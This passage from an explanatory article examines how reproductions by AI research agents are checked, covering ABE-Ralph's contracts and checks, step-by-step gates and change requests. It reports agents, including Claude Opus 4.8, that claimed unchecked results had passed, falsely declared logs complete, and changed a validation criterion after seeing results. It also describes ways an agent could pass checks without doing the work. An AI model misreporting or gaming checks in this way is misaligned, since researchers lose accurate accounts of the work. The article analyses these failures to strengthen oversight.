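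The list of expected runs therefore has to come from the specification, and someone has to fix it before the first run. Let $P$ be the set of runs that the specification requires and $R$ the set of runs with complete output. The check needs two differences:

$$\text{missing} = P \setminus R \qquad\qquad \text{unplanned} = R \setminus P$$

Suppose the launch script for the penalty experiment leaves out the run with the penalty at zero. A checker that uses the script's list reports 18 of 18 runs complete, and it would miss any other omission from the script in the same way, as long as nothing crashes. A checker that uses the specification reports 18 of 19. Unplanned runs matter too, because the agent may have run extra seeds and picked the best.

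An agent can have the right list of required results and still check only part of it. One task given to Claude Opus 4.8 required results for two hardware layouts, A and B, on four benchmarks. The agent's script listed all eight combinations but looked only for the four with layout B. Its output confirmed layout B, but the agent recorded a pass for both layouts. Another task required ten seeds per method, and a script printed the number of runs for each method. One baseline had only one run, but the agent still declared the logs complete.

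Some of the agent's checks had little to do with the requirements. While finishing a paper on molecular energies, Claude Opus 4.8 searched it for compilation errors and leftover placeholders, found none, and reported that every check had passed. It noticed much later that a table in the paper listed only 17 of the method's 27 features.

To avoid these failures, a script should compute the verdict entry by entry, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the list or the script.

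### The contract in ABE-Ralph

ABE-Ralph, the system that Yu and colleagues built for their 30 reproductions, starts from a contract, a structured file that lists the components the code must contain, the protocol (such as datasets, sample sizes and training settings), the metrics and claims to test, and the limits on time and computing power. A contract for the penalty experiment would list the penalty as a required component, specify the full training set and five seeds, and make test accuracy the deciding metric.

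The published example covers the passage-search study. It names two datasets and a keyword-search baseline, BM25, and counts the reproduction as failed if BM25 matches or beats the new method. It also allows smaller batches and fewer epochs from the start, because the experiment has to fit on a laptop GPU.

GPT-4.1 generated this contract. A contract that a model draws from a paper is likely to have gaps, because papers omit many details. *The Last Human-Written Paper* compared 8,921 PaperBench requirements with the papers behind them and found that the papers fully specify only 45.4% of all the requirements and 37.3% of those about code. During the run, the agent will fill any gaps in the contract that the researcher hasn't filled.

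With the contract in place, ABE-Ralph takes the agent through eight steps:

1. Read the contract and extract the goals, constraints and metrics.
2. Find the real datasets, without making up synthetic ones.
3. Find reference code, from an official source or a verified implementation.
4. Write a blueprint of the model and the program.
5. Try the program on five to ten samples.
6. Run the full experiment and save the metrics.
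7. Compare the results with the contract and write a report.
8. Save reusable code for later projects.

The contract also limits how the agent may repair a crash. If the GPU runs out of memory on 256 × 256-pixel images, the agent may halve the micro-batch (the number of images the GPU processes at once) and combine the gradients before each update, but it may not shrink the images to 64 × 64.

This is a sensible default, but a smaller micro-batch isn't safe for every method. SimCLR, one of the 30 studies, learns by comparing each image with the others in its batch, so halving the micro-batch changes the loss. A contract for SimCLR would have to fix the micro-batch size as well.

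Few of the eight steps can stop the run. The published pseudocode has only one explicit stop before the full experiment, for missing data, and it applies only in an optional strict mode. The system's three main checks follow the experiment, so they can reject a result but can't save the computing time.

The agent then gets several rounds to improve its work. The rounds end early if it declares that the results support the hypotheses or that it has nothing left to optimise. An agent that has read the expected scores in the contract could therefore keep revising until its results support the paper's claim.

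### Numerical, semantic and structural checks

The numerical check asks whether the new method beats the baseline as it did in the paper, and whether its score is close to the published one. Let $m_t$ and $m_b$ be the scores of the new method and the baseline in the reproduction. Asterisks mark the published scores, $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

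$$V_{\text{quant}} = \mathbb{I}\big(\operatorname{sign}(m_t - m_b) = \operatorname{sign}(m_t^* - m_b^*)\big) \;\wedge\; \mathbb{I}\left(\frac{|m_t - m_t^*|}{|m_t^*|} \le \epsilon\right)$$

This formula places no condition on how well the baseline performs. If the published accuracies are 92.0% for the new method and 91.2% for the baseline, a reproduction still passes when the new method gets 92.0% and a broken baseline gets 60%. A script that never adds the penalty can also pass, because if its two versions run with different seeds, the "new method" scores higher by chance about half the time.

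The semantic check has a model, $f_\phi$, compare the contract $\mathcal{C}$ with the outcome $\mathcal{S}_E$ and the logs, after converting each to a numerical representation:

$$V_{\text{qual}} = f_\phi\big(\text{Embed}(\mathcal{C}),\, \text{Embed}(\mathcal{S}_E),\, \text{Embed}(\text{Logs})\big) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The structural check compares call graphs, which map the functions in a program that call one another. The agent's graph $G_{\text{impl}}$ must be similar enough to a reference graph $G_{\text{ref}}$, and the program $P$ must satisfy every structural requirement $c$ in the contract:

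$$V_{\text{struct}} = \mathbb{I}\big(\text{Sim}(G_{\text{impl}}, G_{\text{ref}}) \ge \tau\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\forall c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{str}},\; P \models c\big)$$

ABE-Ralph multiplies the three values, so one failure rejects the reproduction.

Similar code structure doesn't prove similar behaviour. A script with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 instead of 0.01 has the same call graph as the correct one. A script that uses plain gradient descent and shrinks the weights directly has a different call graph but trains the same network. Component tests can distinguish these cases because they run the code.

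The pseudocode describes weaker checks than the formulas do:

- **Numerical:** the check looks for an entry for each dataset and for the new method in the results file, but compares no scores. The final decision then ignores its verdict and uses only whether the file exists.
- **Semantic:** a language model receives the paper's claims and the agent's report, without the code or logs.
- **Structural:** the check searches the main script for the names of required modules. The example contract names none, so there would be nothing to find.

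The released program may do more than its pseudocode, but anyone adopting the system should test it with planted faults first.

### What the 30 runs show

Yu and colleagues report a "robust execution rate" of 93%, but only 13 of the 30 runs had no failures. The other 17 had 33 failures between them, in five categories.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent finished 4 of 12 planned conditions for an image generator |
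| Silently degraded protocol | 6 | All nine continuous-control runs crashed, and the report claimed success from a simpler task |
| Core method replaced | 5 | A lookup stood in for the text generator |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | Older networks beat the Vision Transformer |
| Results under the wrong name | 2 | The results file used "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

Sixteen of the 17 flawed runs were incomplete, so simply comparing the finished experiments with the contract could have flagged nearly all of the flawed runs. Three of these runs, including the one on SimCLR, had no results for the main baseline.

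The categories are less reliable. A misnamed results file is a formatting error and does not show whether the method was sound. Both runs with this error were also incomplete, so dropping the category would still leave 17 flawed runs. The main text uses the passage-search study as its example of a naming error, but the appendix lists that study as clean.

The count of five replaced methods is probably too high. According to the case notes, two of the five agents never ran the main baseline, one trained on the wrong tasks, and one had unstable training. Only the lookup case resembles a replacement, and the two accounts of that run conflict.

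The evidence that ABE-Ralph improves reproductions is also limited. It scored 58.8 out of 100 on a composite of design, reliability, rigour and completeness, compared with 51.0 for Claude Code, which received equivalent instructions in its prompt. On alignment, the measure closest to implementation fidelity, ABE-Ralph scored 90 and Claude Code 78, but the composite doesn't include this score. Yu and colleagues give no failure counts for the other systems, so their study can't show whether ABE-Ralph reduces the number of skipped steps.

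They also ran an ablation. The full system scored 44.2, and the score fell by 5.5 points without the semantic check, 1.6 without the structural check and 0.7 without the numerical check. They conclude that the semantic check matters most.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks. The full system scored 58.8 in one experiment and 44.2 in the other, an unexplained gap much larger than any of the three losses. Different tasks or scoring could account for it. The ablation also worked by deleting instructions from the agent's prompt, such as those for the semantic check, which told the agent to audit the work in depth and look for root causes. The 5.5-point loss therefore suggests that such instructions help, but it doesn't measure what an independent check would add.

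### Checking each step as it finishes

In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) put the checks between steps. Their agents, at the Chinese company Kuaishou, adapt published methods to a recommender system. The harness checks any output that feeds a later step, decides whether an experiment runs, or supports a claim:

1. A producer writes the output in a fixed format, for example as a proposal, a code change or an experiment specification.
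2. An evidence checker compares it with the paper, code and logs available at that point, and lists specific conflicts.
3. A requirement reviewer lists what the next step needs without seeing the output. The harness then tells the producer what is missing.
4. If there are no conflicts or gaps, the harness releases the output. Otherwise the producer revises it, and both checks run again.
5. If the output still fails after a fixed number of repairs, the harness stops that line of work, returns to an earlier valid state or asks for help.

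The producer and the two checkers work in separate contexts and don't see each other's reasoning. Hiding the output from the requirement reviewer helps prevent the 41-of-41 mistake. If a plan for the penalty experiment never mentions the zero-penalty run, a reader could easily overlook the gap. A reviewer who has to write down what the experiment needs is more likely to include that run.

| Measure | Without repairs | With checks and repairs |
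|---|---|---|
| Proposals that pass the gate | 73.3% | 100% |
| Code completeness | 92% | 97% |
| Code observability | 67% | 100% |
| Code alignment with the proposal | 50% | 52% |

Of the 15 proposal cases, 11 passed on the first attempt and the other four within three repairs. The gate's own criteria defined a pass, so 100% acceptance doesn't show that the proposals were right. The gain in observability, presumably how much the code records about its own run, would make a later audit easier. But alignment, the measure closest to fidelity, barely changed.

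One reason may be that the producer and both checkers used the same model, GLM-5.2. Separate contexts stop a checker from adopting the producer's reasoning, but they don't remove blind spots that come from the model. When Zhuang and colleagues audited the accepted outputs, they could trace all 479 evidence passages to a source. But the outputs covered only 458 of the 524 blocks in the papers' method sections, so about one in eight was missing even though every proposal had passed.

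An agent that can return to an earlier state can also report its best version instead of its final one. In 22 of 30 adaptations, the last round performed worse than an earlier one.

### What gates cost

Every check sometimes stops a correct run, and adding checks makes this more likely. If a run has 20 checks and each independently rejects 2% of correct outputs, a faultless run has a $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, chance of being stopped at least once. With four checks, the chance is 8%. It therefore makes sense to use only a few checks and place them where a mistake would become hard or impossible to undo.

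| Before the agent may | The gate requires |
|---|---|
| Start tuning | A correct weight update in one training step, and the right number of training images |
| Start the final runs | Five validation scores for each version |
| Open the test set | Frozen settings, and a zero-penalty run that matches the baseline |
| Write the results table | A log for every planned run |

A gate that needs a person's approval also delays the run. An agent that asks at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m. the next day waits 15 hours, slightly longer than the average submission took in the study by Lee and colleagues. The agent can use some of that time for work that doesn't depend on the answer.

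A very strict check can score well on accuracy while preventing all progress. Zhuang and colleagues tested a controller that decides whether a lesson from an earlier experiment applies to a new one. The controller was right 67.2% of the time. Rejecting every lesson would have been right 79.7% of the time, but the agent would never have tried any of them.

Contracts can be too rigid for exploratory research. Menzo and colleagues recommend letting an agent write its own code while a method is still changing, and keeping the established parts fixed. The scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues loosened some of their task descriptions for similar reasons. One draft, on simulating plasma waves with a quantum chip, required the agent to choose a plasma effect before running anything. It wasn't clear in advance which effects each version of the model could describe, so the revised task required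 the agent to choose a version of the model instead.

Agents can also learn to pass a check without doing the work. Suppose a faulty output has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt and the revisions never fix the fault. If the agent gets one attempt and three repairs, the faulty output will pass 59% of the time. If a check searches the code for module names, an agent can pass it by defining a module it never uses.

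Badly designed gates can discourage honest reporting. ABE-Ralph assigns failure categories by searching for phrases, and it counts "from scratch" as a sign of silent degradation. Many studies legitimately train from scratch, but an agent that reports doing so could still get the label, and could avoid it by leaving the phrase out.

Hiding the expected results from an agent makes it harder for the agent to work backwards from them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposes keeping results in a separate folder, so that a verifying agent can read the method without seeing the numbers it should reproduce. ABE-Ralph's contract instead puts the method and the expected results in one file.

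### Asking for a change and recording it

Some departures from a specification are reasonable. The baseline run with one seed instead of ten placed its measurements on a fixed grid, so every seed would have given the same result. A researcher could have approved this change in a minute, but none did, so the requirement remained unmet. The agent's claim that every method had ten seeds was also false.

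The task with two hardware layouts is less clear-cut. On two benchmarks, the agent confirmed that its method and the unmodified one produced identical circuits for layout A. It skipped the runs for the other two, which needed the most compute, and used the unmodified method's numbers instead, explaining this in a log of its attempts. Its reasoning may be sound, but the agent should have asked first and marked those entries as inferred.

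A change of criterion needs more care when the agent has already seen the results. In a plasma simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 had set a maximum error of 0.30 for validating its smaller runs. Two of the four points failed, one with an error of 0.81. The agent then argued that a different comparison was the correct test, and three of the four points passed it. A digital fingerprint confirmed that the original plan file was unchanged, but not that the agent had followed it. The paper disclosed the failed test, so readers could judge the new one.

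Lee and colleagues require the agent to save its plan before the validation runs, log any approach it abandons, and disclose in the paper any change to a component that should have stayed fixed. In one task, the scientists replaced a ban on changing the network's architecture with a rule that allowed a change if the agent justified and disclosed it, tested its effect with an ablation, and gave the compared methods the same computing budget.

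Written rules alone don't produce good records, though. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate versions of required files or records, such as saved plans and logs of attempts. The harness can automate some of this by saving the plan, adding timestamps and blocking any changed experiment that lacks a change request. *The Last Human-Written Paper* also tags each event as coming from the user or the AI, and keeps failed approaches in the record. In its tests, records of earlier failures sped up later work but could also keep a capable agent from trying something new.

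In the penalty experiment, suppose training is slower than expected. After tuning, the agent has 60 GPU hours left, and each of the nine remaining runs takes nine hours. It could submit this request:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Five seeds per version |
| Proposed change | Three seeds per version |
| Reason | The remaining runs need 81 GPU hours, and 60 are left |
| Evidence | Running times in the ten tuning logs |
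| Alternative considered | Fewer epochs, which would change how both versions train |
| Results seen so far | Validation scores only |
| Effect on the claim | The standard error of the difference rises from 0.32 to 0.41 points |
| Decision | The researcher approves, before the agent opens the test set |
| Wording in the paper | "Three seeds per version (five planned)" |

The remaining five runs then take 45 GPU hours. The harness removes four runs from the list of expected runs and keeps the original list beside it. The completion check now looks for 15 runs, and a reader can see that the specification required 19.
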